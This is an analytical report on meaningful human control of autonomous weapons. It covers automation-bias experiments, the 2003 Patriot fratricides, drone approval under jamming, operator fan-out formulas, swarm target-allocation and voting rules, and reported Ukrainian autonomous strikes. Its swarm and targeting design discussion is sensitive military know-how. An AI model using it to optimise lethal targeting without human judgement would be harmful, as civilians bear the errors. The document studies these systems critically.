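The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, a commander wants to destroy launchers and spare civilians. The munition tracks both reasons if it would attack a launcher on an empty road but not one beside a school bus. The system here includes the people and procedures around the machine, so software that cannot recognise a bus may still be part of a system that tracks the commander's reasons if the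 commander sends it only to places without buses.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designed or used the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold him or her to account for those effects. An operator who has never learned how the recognition software fails does not meet this condition, even if he or she can abort an attack.

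Neither condition requires anyone to approve each attack, so a ship defence gun in automatic mode could satisfy both. A drone could fail both even if its operator approves every suggestion, if the operator does so without reading them. The word "relevant" is hard to apply because people at war disagree about which reasons ought to count. A munition that carries out an unlawful order, for example, responds to the commander's reasons but not to the ones that ought to count. Tracking is also hard to verify, because it concerns what the system would do in situations that have not occurred. Testers can partly check this by changing one fact in a simulated scene, such as adding the bus, and seeing whether the attack stops.

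American policy avoids the word "control". The Pentagon's 2012 directive required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the 2023 version kept the phrase. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) report in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* that the United States considers "control" misleading and too restrictive, because it may suggest that a weapon needs constant human input. An American delegation told the expert group in Geneva that someone "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes would exercise little judgement, if any. The delegation added that people can exercise judgement through automation.

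Article 36 and the United States agree that a button press is not enough. Article 36 asks for a better-informed person at each attack, while the United States allows much of the judgement to take place earlier, when engineers design and test the weapon and commanders decide where to use it. Firlej and Taeihagh call the power to override a machine "direct control" and well-founded trust in its performance "indirect control". The US directive calls for both, since it requires thorough testing and, in some cases, further input from the operator.

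The American standard of "appropriate" human judgement allows for ship defences, where nobody could approve each shot. But it sets no minimum, so an outsider would struggle to show that a given level of judgement was inappropriate. "Meaningful" human control is just as vague until someone defines its conditions. The practical difference is that the campaign group Article 36 demands human control over individual attacks.

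### How people use a machine's advice

Whether human approval protects anyone depends on how often operators correct the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which they follow its wrong advice. Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject advice they should trust.

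*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two simulated drone missions. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with one for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they either fired a missile or withdrew. The robot described itself as fallible, but it did not analyse the photographs at all and disagreed at random in half of the rounds.

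| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students, in a laboratory | 423 American adults, online |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, a life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than one projected on a screen. In the second, people deferred to a humanoid in 67.9 per cent of disagreements and to a plain machine with a text box in 65.1 per cent. In both experiments, people were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", which suggests that they took the killing seriously.

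The word "overtrust" needs some qualification, because deferring to the robot can be reasonable. Suppose someone is right 72 per cent of the time and believes the robot is right 70 per cent of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, the chance that the person's own answer is right is (0.72 × 0.30) ÷ (0.72 × 0.30 + 0.28 × 0.70), or 52 per cent. On those assumptions, deferring barely lowers the chance of being right. The students felt only 55 per cent sure of their first answers on average, and someone that unsure would have good reason to switch.

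The students' mistake was to believe that the robot was competent, and they could hardly have discovered that it wasn't. The random robot disagreed with them in six of the 12 rounds, and one that was right 70 per cent of the time would have disagreed in about five. Nobody told them which answers were correct. A drone operator who seldom learns who was in the vehicle has the same problem, and may use poor software for months without noticing.

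The task tested untrained people's memory of photographs, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that it did not resemble military procedures. They suggest making operators deliberate before they receive advice, or giving advice only on request. Stating an opinion first would not be enough deliberation, since the participants had already committed to an answer and still reversed it most of the time.

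A task somewhat closer to military work gave lower figures. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 1,000 adults in each of nine countries to classify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds, each person completed ten test rounds, with parts of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI then offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random. The instructions described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in training. People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they could.

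In Horowitz and Kahn's study, the estimated probability that participants changed their answers after AI advice was 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the machine and that more knowledge corrects this. However, a changed answer may be an improvement, so these figures measure reliance on the AI, not error. Better evidence comes from participants who had done badly during practice. Among them, the share of changes that were improvements rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased. The effect is small, and the regressions account for only about 2 per cent of the variation in whether participants changed their answers.

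Most participants had little skill of their own to abandon. On average, they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing.

Military training may make more difference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who did the same task in May 2025, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Counting only rounds in which the advice was wrong, the estimates were about 8 and 18 per cent. Cadets also paid more attention to the quality of the AI, switching almost twice as often for a well-tested system as for one still in training, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

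The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77 per cent right in practice against 52 per cent for the civilians. The difference in following bad advice remained after adjusting for this gap in skill, but the study cannot show that training caused the difference. The cadets were also volunteers, the two surveys were three years apart, and nobody was under fire.

Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as widespread algorithm aversion. This figure is doubtful. They say they counted rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but their 516 cadet trials nearly match the total number of easy rounds with any AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524). If the count includes rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed, many of the "rejections" came from cadets who had no reason to change their answer.

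Better software won't necessarily make operators better at checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a detector raises 100 false alarms and its operator catches 80. An improved version raises only 20, but its operator trusts it more and catches 10. Wrongful attacks fall from 20 to 10, so the improvement is worth having, but the human check now stops half of the errors instead of four fifths.

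### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air defence system can run in semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, or in automatic mode, with a human on the loop. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes its history in *Patriot Wars* (2017). The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would have been a target. The Patriot works lower down, among airliners and friendly jets. When the army introduced it in 1984, it advised against using the automatic mode.

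This changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles that left too little time for step-by-step human control. According to Hawley, apparent success made the army complacent. In 1992 he urged caution about automatic mode, but system and training developers did not act on his warnings.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The battery had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and fired under rules for self-defence, according to an article on the Australian Army site The Cove. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* lists causes found by the Royal Air Force's inquiry, including the way the system classified targets, the rules for firing, the aircraft's failure to broadcast its friendly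 signal, and "autonomous operation" of the battery. The inquiry used that last phrase to mean that the crew was working without full communications with its headquarters, and so lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have helped it recognise the Tornado as friendly.

Commanders responded by keeping the Patriots in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until a person had taken a second look. Soon afterwards, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile on a radar screen. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18.

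The two shootdowns killed three airmen: Kevin Main and David Williams in the Tornado, and Nathan White in the F/A-18. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports a third incident, in which an American jet fired on a Patriot radar. Hawley counts only 11 engagements of supposed ballistic missiles in that war, including the two shootdowns. False alarms do the most damage when, as in that war, there are many friendly aircraft in the sky and few enemy missiles.

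In the second shootdown, the system was on standby and could not launch a missile until an officer gave an order. This was not control under the tracking condition, because the officer meant only to be ready in case the incoming missile was real, but the system processed the order as permission to fire. It is also doubtful that the tracing condition was met, since the officer either did not know or did not remember what the order would do in that mode. An army board recommended a formal reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair, because the board judged the officer with hindsight and the crews had done what the army trained them to do.

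Hawley blames the army for trusting the automation naively, preparing crews poorly and not recognising that supervising an automatic system is a different job from operating one. A general described the supervising job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley also faults the design, which gave operators few chances to influence an automatic engagement. He is not a neutral witness, because he had predicted this kind of trouble, but he wrote his warning 11 years before the shootdowns.

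*Machine Failing* (2024) places the cause earlier, in flaws in how the military acquires and develops software. This is compatible with Hawley's account, because an operator's mistake may begin with a contractor's design. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* goes too far in calling it a myth that the main risks of military AI lie in the technology. The cases of the misclassified Tornado and the false missile both began with equipment errors that the crews failed to catch.

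Organisations can nevertheless use similar machines very differently. According to a 2024 study by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the army favours the Patriot's automation, while the navy favours the human on its Aegis ships. The navy's practice is also dangerous, because people can override a machine that is right. Mandatory human approval would not have saved the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down, because the crew overrode correct data from Aegis.

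### Whether people can still approve each attack

Michael Carey, head of the American Society for AI, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that the requirement for a human to approve every lethal engagement is "effectively dead". Approval needs a communications link, time to decide and the operator's attention, and he argues that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. Jamming routinely cuts the link in a belt that one Ukrainian commander puts at 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front. There, the operator's role often ends when the drone locks on, hundreds of metres from impact. Where links survive, operators report more engagements than they can properly review. Carey writes that operators who approve targets in seconds often just formally endorse the machine's judgement.

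The lock-on example is weaker than it looks, because an operator who picks out a vehicle and then loses contact has already approved that attack. The crew of the Ukrainian Bumblebee drone did this when it confirmed the warehouse before switching on the lock. Jamming removed the ability to call the drone back if a civilian appeared or the lock slipped. That loss matters because the law requires attackers to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful, but it is separate from the loss of approval. Jamming prevents approval only if it cuts the link before anyone has chosen a target.

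Even then, an army can still require human approval. A drone that cannot get it can turn back, crash in a field or keep circling until the link returns. The army misses a target, which may later kill some of its soldiers. If its enemy has no such rule, it may find these losses unacceptable, which is a serious military argument against requiring approval. But a government could accept the losses where the targets are people, and still let drones attack empty vehicles without approval.

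Carey concedes two exceptions. Fibre-optic drones trail a thin cable, so the enemy has no radio link to jam, although the cable limits their range and can snag or break. Forces can also still approve attacks deliberately where the enemy cannot interfere much. He therefore claims only that approval cannot be the primary safeguard. He adds that a safeguard that works only in ideal conditions is worse than none. This does not follow if people know when the safeguard stops working and then use another, but the claim is a fair warning about officials who promise a human in the loop without saying what happens when the link fails.

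A cable restores the operator's link to the system but doesn't give the operator more time or attention. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, draws on older research to warn that time pressure may make oversight more formal than meaningful. Sometimes the enemy imposes that pressure, as when a missile leaves a ship's crew only seconds to react, but in other cases commanders create much of it themselves. Kahn and colleagues report that the American Maven system let a unit of 20 people match the targeting performance of a cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

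Militaries could use the time saved to check each target or to attack more of them. Planned attacks on bridges, depots and headquarters rarely have to happen within seconds. If officers approve these targets too quickly to examine them, commanders can slow the pace or assign more people. Doing so is harder when one operator supervises many drones, a problem that arises with teams and swarms.

Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger, argues for keeping people in the decision in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), published by the Modern War Institute. In August 2009 his platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

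Human judgement produced the error in the story, and Ramos accepts that a machine might have helped by combining the sensor reports and flagging contradictions. But he objects to letting the machine decide. He argues that soldiers in close combat must infer intent from context, because a child crouching by the road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are simpler.

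His case describes well what the decision requires, but it is weaker as proof that machines can never make it, because knowing that software processes pixels does not tell us how often it will be wrong. Finding that out would require comparing the errors soldiers and machines make in the same scenes, which one man's experience cannot do. For now, the lack of such a comparison is a reason not to remove the soldier, particularly where the target is a person whose behaviour determines whether an attack is lawful.

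Ramos and Carey disagree less than their titles suggest. Ramos writes about infantry fighting at close range, often among civilians, and Carey mainly about drones over a belt where almost nothing can move safely. Both want human judgement, but Carey would have commanders exercise it before launch, when they choose what to program a weapon to do and where to let it operate. This may work well on an empty stretch of front, but it offers less protection to a family that drives into the area after the commander has approved it, if the drone cannot recognise them and nobody can call it back.

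## How teams and swarms divide a lethal decision

When one operator supervises one loitering munition, investigators can usually work out who chose the target and who could have stopped the attack. This becomes harder when several people and machines share the work. One drone may spot a farm lorry, a program may mislabel it as a rocket launcher, an officer may approve a strike, and another drone may carry it out. This can happen even when each step is done competently with the information available.

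The drones in a swarm coordinate among themselves after launch. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, describes this coordination as decentralised, with each drone following fairly simple local rules that combine to produce the group's complex behaviour. A large group of drones is not a swarm if people do the coordinating. In June 2025, in an operation called Spider's Web, Ukraine launched about 100 small drones at Russian airbases in several time zones. Burak Oktenli notes in the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) that each drone was reportedly flown by its own pilot, so people coordinated the attack.

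### Who does what in four arrangements

| Arrangement | Finding and identifying | Choosing the target | Attacking | What nobody sees alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operator with several drones | Each drone searches and labels objects; the operator checks the pictures | The operator, one request at a time | The drone, after approval | All the scenes at once, because the operator studies one while the others change |
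| A crewed fighter with uncrewed wingmen | The aircraft's sensors and software; a person confirms that the object is hostile | The pilot or another operator | The wingman, after a person authorises release | The wingman's full sensor data together with the pilot's knowledge of the mission |
| A chain of sensor, recommending software, officer and shooter | Sensors collect the data and software ranks possible targets | The officer, from the software's list | The shooter | The whole path from the first sighting to the point of aim |
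| A swarm that allocates targets | The drones, within an area that people have set | People choose the targets or only the kind of target; the drones decide which of them attacks what | The drones | The reasons for the whole allocation, since each drone acts on its own readings and its neighbours' messages |

Doubts tend to disappear as a report moves along the chain. Suppose an analyst writes that a lorry seen an hour ago is probably a launcher. The software turns this into a score of 0.8, the officer sees a red symbol on a map, and the shooter receives coordinates. A school bus has since parked there, but the analyst doesn't know that, and the shooter doesn't know the sighting is an hour old. Longo, writing mainly about disaster response, describes a similar problem with swarm displays, where the operator sees only what software has already filtered, merged and scored.

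Designers can show the operator more of the uncertainty, for instance by displaying the age of each sighting next to the symbol. But the operator then needs longer to read each request and can supervise fewer machines.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Engineers call the number of robots that one person can operate at once the fan-out. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, related it to how long a robot stays active and how long a person must spend on it. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, use two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can be expected to work unattended before its performance falls below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is how long a person must then spend to bring its performance back up. The formula is:

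machines per operator = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can search for 120 seconds before it needs new instructions, and an operator takes 20 seconds to give them. While one drone searches, the operator can instruct six others, so one operator can handle seven drones.

This assumes that the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs help. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) point out that drones often have to wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed the problem. They add this waiting time to the interaction time. If each drone waits 20 seconds on average, the operator can manage 120 ÷ (20 + 20) + 1 = 4 drones.

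Cummings and Mitchell simulated an attack on enemy air defences in which each operator supervised four highly autonomous drones, changed their routes when something unexpected happened, and sometimes armed and fired their weapons. When their model included the time drones spent waiting for the operator, its estimate of how many drones one person could handle fell by up to 67 per cent, mostly because operators had lost track of what was happening. Even in a highly automated system that needed people only for exceptions, operators still had to notice when a drone was in trouble, and the estimate fell by 36 per cent.

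Seven drones would also leave the operator no rest, since seven 20-second interactions fill the whole 140-second cycle. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In the example, four drones keep the operator busy 57 per cent of the time and five drones 71 per cent, so this limit also suggests about four.

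The number of robots one person can handle also depends on how long the operator thinks each robot can work alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates that estimate from the time the robot can actually work alone. A nervous operator who checks a drone every 60 seconds, although it could manage for 120, has less time for the others. In the study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle, and the gap between the operator's estimate and the robot's ability helped explain why.

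The formula has three larger gaps when the machines are armed:

- It deals in averages. If seven drones find possible targets at the same moment and each request takes 20 seconds, the last one waits two minutes. A lorry travelling at 60 kilometres per hour covers 2 kilometres in that time.
- It treats the robots as independent. Crandall and colleagues call robots independent if one cannot do another's job and its performance doesn't depend on the others. Members of a swarm replace and rely on one another, so a fault in one can create work with several.
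- It measures whether the drones keep working acceptably, and a drone can fly perfectly towards the wrong lorry. If the operator spends 5 seconds on each request instead of 20, the formula raises the limit from seven drones to 25, although each decision to attack has become hastier.

An army that claims one person can control 25 armed drones should also state how long that person has to judge each attack.

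One operator can control many more machines by commanding groups instead of single machines. The US defence research agency DARPA studied teams of up to 250 air and ground robots in a programme called OFFSET. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* describes the programme's eventual aim as a single pilot steering 250 drones through a mock city. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, reports that field studies in the programme showed one person could supervise 100 robots of different kinds, but the measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold. Someone with 100 robots may be able to send a group to search a street, but would need more than 33 minutes to examine 100 separate attacks at 20 seconds each.

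### How a swarm shares out targets

A swarm that has found several targets must decide which drone attacks which. Suppose drone A is 4 kilometres from a launcher and 5 from a radar, and drone B is 5 kilometres from the launcher and 9 from the radar. If each attacks the nearest target, both dive on the launcher and the radar survives. If A takes the launcher and B the radar, they fly 13 kilometres in total, compared with 10 if they swap. A program that minimises the total distance therefore sends A to the radar and B to the launcher, even though A is closer to the launcher.

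An investigator who examined only drone A could not explain this choice, because it depended on where B was. The choice can also change in flight. If the enemy shoots down B kilometres away, the program may send A to the launcher instead, and the radar crew survives. Real programs may also weigh battery charge, warheads and the importance of each target. Scientific American describes an American project in which bombs communicate to decide which bomb hits which target. The project's engineers rehearsed the tactic in a simulator called Colosseum, with a digital copy of every weapon.

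If a person has approved both the launcher and the radar as targets, the choice of which drone attacks which target mostly affects efficiency. It can still affect civilians, for example if the program assigns a target beside a house to the drone with the larger warhead. Allocation matters much more when people have approved only an area and a kind of target. The drones then also choose which objects to attack, so the swarm selects and engages targets as an autonomous weapon system does.

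### Three ways to reach a joint decision

The members of a group also need a composition rule, which turns their separate readings or votes into one action. Oktenli describes three:

- Every member must confirm. The group attacks only when each drone's own threshold for a target has been met.
- Enough members must succeed. The planners accept losses, and the operation works if enough drones reach their targets.
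- A leader decides and the others follow.

Oktenli compares the first rule to Ukraine's small drone teams early in the war with Russia, the second to Ukraine's growing use of coordinated drones, and the third to Russian long-range strikes. The comparisons are loose. People made the confirmations in the early Ukrainian teams, so that example cannot show how well a group of programs would check one another.

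A swarm's strike can succeed when only some of its drones reach the target, which makes the strike more reliable without making any drone more accurate. Suppose each of ten drones independently has a 40 per cent chance of reaching its target, and the commander needs three hits. The chance of at least three is 83 per cent. But on average six drones go astray, and a commander who knows only that the strike succeeded doesn't know whether they fell in a field or on a house.

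A group can also identify a target by requiring a quota of its members to agree. Suppose three drones look at the same object and their errors are independent. Each recognises a real launcher 90 per cent of the time and mistakes a harmless object for a launcher 10 per cent of the time. If all three must agree, the group recognises a real launcher 72.9 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and mistakes a harmless object for one 0.1 per cent of the time. If two are enough, those rates rise to 97.2 per cent (3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.729) and 2.8 per cent.

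The last three columns of the table apply the rules to the area used earlier, with 50 launchers and 10,000 harmless objects.

| Rule | Launchers recognised | False alarms | Launchers flagged | Harmless objects flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One drone, or a leader that the others follow | 90% | 10% | 45 | 1,000 | 4% |
| All three must agree | 72.9% | 0.1% | 36 | 10 | 78% |
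| Two of three must agree | 97.2% | 2.8% | 49 | 280 | 15% |
| Any one is enough | 99.9% | 27.1% | 50 | 2,710 | 2% |

A majority vote misses fewer launchers than a single drone and raises fewer false alarms. But where harmless objects are this common, most alarms are correct only when all the drones must agree, and that rule misses more than a quarter of the launchers. Letting any one drone trigger the alarm may suit a search, in which an analyst examines every result, but it would be a terrible rule for an attack.

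Calling off an attack needs the opposite rule, which lets any one drone stop it. Suppose each of three drones has a 90 per cent chance of noticing that a bus has pulled up beside the launcher. If any one of them can stop the attack, they stop it 99.9 per cent of the time. If all three must agree, they stop it only 72.9 per cent of the time, and the attack goes ahead in more than a quarter of cases. A designer who required unanimity for every decision out of caution would therefore make attacks harder to stop as well as harder to start.

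The best-known unanimity rule is the two-person rule for American Minuteman II nuclear missiles, which launch only if both officers turn their keys. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) uses this rule as an example and models a group decision as a tree. At each branching point the participants act, and a fixed function of their actions determines the next branch. Some participants may act without influencing the result.

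This suggests testing any team that includes a human by changing only the operator's answer and seeing whether the outcome changes. If two votes are enough and the operator has only one of the three votes, two drones can outvote the operator, who then takes part in the decision but has no veto. To keep a human in the loop, the designer has to require the operator's approval in addition to whatever the machines decide.

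### When the members make the same mistake

The figures for three drones assume that the drones make errors independently. But drones of one model usually run the same software, trained on the same pictures. If one drone mistakes a lorry carrying pipes for a launcher, the other two probably will too. In the extreme case, all three always give the same answer, and every rule in the table produces 90 per cent detection and 10 per cent false alarms, the same as one drone.

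Partial overlap is almost as harmful. Suppose 5 per cent of harmless objects look enough like a launcher to fool all three drones, and the rest of each drone's false alarms are independent. Each drone still has a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, so testing any single drone would not reveal the overlap. But the rate of unanimous false alarms rises from 0.1 to about 5 per cent. Among 10,000 harmless objects, all three drones would wrongly agree on about 500 instead of 10.

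A majority vote also produces more false alarms, at a rate of 5.8 per cent instead of 2.8. An officer may still trust three confirmations more than one, as people tend to trust machines that seem reliable. Mixing sensors helps, since pipes on a lorry may look like a launcher on camera but won't emit a launcher's radio traffic for a receiver to pick up. Testers should therefore present the same difficult scenes to the whole group and count how often its members fail together.

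When a lead drone decides whether to attack, the other drones' sensors add nothing to the decision unless those drones can refuse. Oktenli writes that an enemy who misleads the leader passes the error on to every follower. With ten drones, one false alarm can send ten warheads to the wrong place. If each follower had to confirm the target before diving, a decoy would have to fool the followers too. However, a decoy that fools the leader will often fool identical followers.

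Oktenli also describes a slower form of deception, in which an enemy distorts a swarm's shared picture by feeding it false information over weeks. All the drones then agree, and nothing in their records looks inconsistent. Voting doesn't protect against this, because all the votes are based on the same false picture. He calls such manipulation plausible in Ukraine, where each side has spent months learning to deceive the other's sensors, but he doesn't report a case of it.

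### Swarmer's software in Ukraine

The best-described combat use of coordinated drones involves software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, relies mainly on the company's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, and an unnamed senior Ukrainian officer. The officer said Ukrainian forces first used the software to lay mines and later used it against Russian soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. He said his own unit had used it more than a hundred times.

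In a common mission, one reconnaissance drone and two drones with small bombs attack a trench. An operator gives them a zone to search for an enemy position. The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the other two, and the drones then decide among themselves which of them drops the bombs and when. They can also change the plan if one runs low on battery.

It is less clear when the human approves the attack. According to the report, the operator gives the drones "the command to engage when it is spotted". This could mean that the operator waits for the drones to find a trench and then orders the attack, in which case a person chooses the target and the drones determine only the sequence and timing. It could also mean that the operator gives the command in advance and the drones attack whatever position they find in the zone. The group would then be an autonomous weapon system under most current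 definitions. Kupriienko's summary, "You set the target and the drones do the rest", fits either reading. The company also says a human ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger, which supports the first reading.

The claimed saving in personnel is real but modest. A mission needs three people (a planner, a drone operator and a navigator), and the officer says it would take nine without the software. Missions usually use three drones, so that would be one person per drone instead of three. The saving would be larger if the same crew could run the eight drones that the officer says other units have used. Kupriienko says the company has tested 25 drones together and is preparing a test with more than 100.

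Communication becomes harder as the group grows. The officer said that at one stage the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded the network. If every drone connects directly to every other, 3 drones have 3 connections, 8 have 28, and 100 have 4,950. Larger swarms therefore have to limit which drones communicate with each other, and this also limits the information each drone has.

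The numbers of missions, drones and crew come from people who make or use the software. Analysts told the newspaper that these operations were the first regular use of swarms in combat they had heard of. Bob Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, said that they fell short of what many people would call a full swarm, in which hundreds of drones might move and react together. But he thought that even a little autonomous teamwork would be impressive. Small teams of drones probably do coordinate in combat, but the available evidence does not show how often they hit the wrong target.

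There is even less evidence about the Israeli swarm that reportedly located and attacked militants in Gaza in 2021. Israeli military officials described it to local media that year, and the military does not appear to have discussed swarms since.

### The ten drones near Bakhmut

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a test of ten Ukrainian drones in about mid-2024. Near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, the drones reportedly cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard software, and attacked without a human decision. Their makers called this setting "Terminator mode". The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it.

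24 Канал's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, a Ukrainian summary of reports in New Scientist and Ars Technica, describes how the developers judged the result without video from the drones. Afterwards the team sent ordinary piloted drones over the area, and according to Kokhanovskyy they found a couple of dead Russian soldiers and one destroyed lorry.

This is weak evidence that the autonomous drones killed those soldiers. Other weapons were in use around Chasiv Yar, and nobody has published footage of the attack. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest in the technology. He now works on automatic interceptors for Russian attack drones, and said he would very much like to use them without human confirmation. The test is still plausible, since drones that recognise vehicles and people already existed in 2024.

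Kokhanovskyy's description also doesn't show that the ten drones coordinated. If each one searched and attacked alone, the test involved ten autonomous weapons launched together, and two of them could have attacked the same lorry. In either case, the human decision was to launch them into that zone. Kokhanovskyy said the drones would destroy whatever they found there, so civilians and wounded soldiers were safe only if they were outside the zone or the software recognised them as such.

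The test was reportedly a one-off because Ukrainian rules effectively forbid AI from making the final decision to strike. Major Danylo Polozhukhno of Ukraine's 21st separate regiment of unmanned systems said his forces do not use drones that choose and hit targets without an operator.

### Wingmen and the person who releases the weapon

The US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft are uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters and can carry sensors, jammers or missiles. In July 2026 one of them, Anduril's YFQ-44A, fired a missile for the first time, over the Mojave Desert in California. *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the missile was inert and the target digital. *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (Indian Defense News, 2026) describes a similar test in November, in which General Atomics' YFQ-42A fired at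 a digital target from an internal weapons bay.

*Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (DVIDS, 2026), the Air Force's release on the July test, states that the aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release one. General Dale White says in the same release that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". These statements can both be true if a person approves a particular shot and software then handles the remaining steps, such as preparing the missile and choosing the moment of release. They would conflict if the "parameters" were only an area and a type of aircraft, because the pilot would then have approved a category of targets rather than a particular shot.

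New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* supports the first interpretation. It reports that the software found the target, locked on and calculated an intercept course, a supervisor on the ground gave the order to fire, and the computer released the missile. The Air Force's announcement doesn't mention a supervisor on the ground, and New Atlas calls the missile live, which contradicts what an Air Force spokesperson told Stassis. New Atlas may be right about the order to fire, but this needs confirmation.

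Air Force officers have described a similar division of work for combat. Aerospace America's *Air Force Pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft From Concept to Combat Readiness* reports that the software can help identify threats and recommend attacks, while operators confirm that the object is hostile and authorise the weapon's release. In DefenseScoop's *‘Live, live, die’*, Brigadier General Joseph Kunkel imagines a person going through the possible targets and telling the aircraft which to spare and which to attack. Another officer in the article promises a human "in or on the loop", which is less strict because a human on the loop can only veto an attack.

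The person who gives the order to kill may see the target only as a symbol. At long range, so may a pilot firing a missile from their own aircraft, but that pilot knows which sensors produced the symbol and whether they have been working properly. With wingmen, the symbol may combine readings from several aircraft, and the pilot has less time to question it. If flying the fighter takes half of the pilot's attention, the pilot could handle only three machines instead of the seven in the earlier example, and allowing for waiting time would reduce that number further.

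Published tests have stayed at or below that number. Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force Deploys Open Autonomy System Across YFQ-44A and YFQ-42* describes a July 2025 exercise in which the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two uncrewed XQ-58A aircraft. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* reports a flight in which an F-22 pilot gave broad commands to a single YFQ-44A, whose software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat. The Air Force did not disclose which combat tasks the aircraft simulated. None of the missile tests required anyone to tell an enemy aircraft from an airliner, so they show that the release procedure works but give little evidence of how well a busy pilot would identify targets.

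### Software that recommends targets

Targeting software can influence an attack without controlling any weapon. Small Wars Journal summarises the American approach as letting AI help detect, identify or rank targets while a human keeps authority over the final decision. How much control this gives the human depends on what they can check and how many recommendations arrive. If software proposes 100 targets a day, one officer can review them all in 33 minutes by spending 20 seconds on each. Spending 20 minutes on each would take 33 hours and require five officers on eight-hour shifts.

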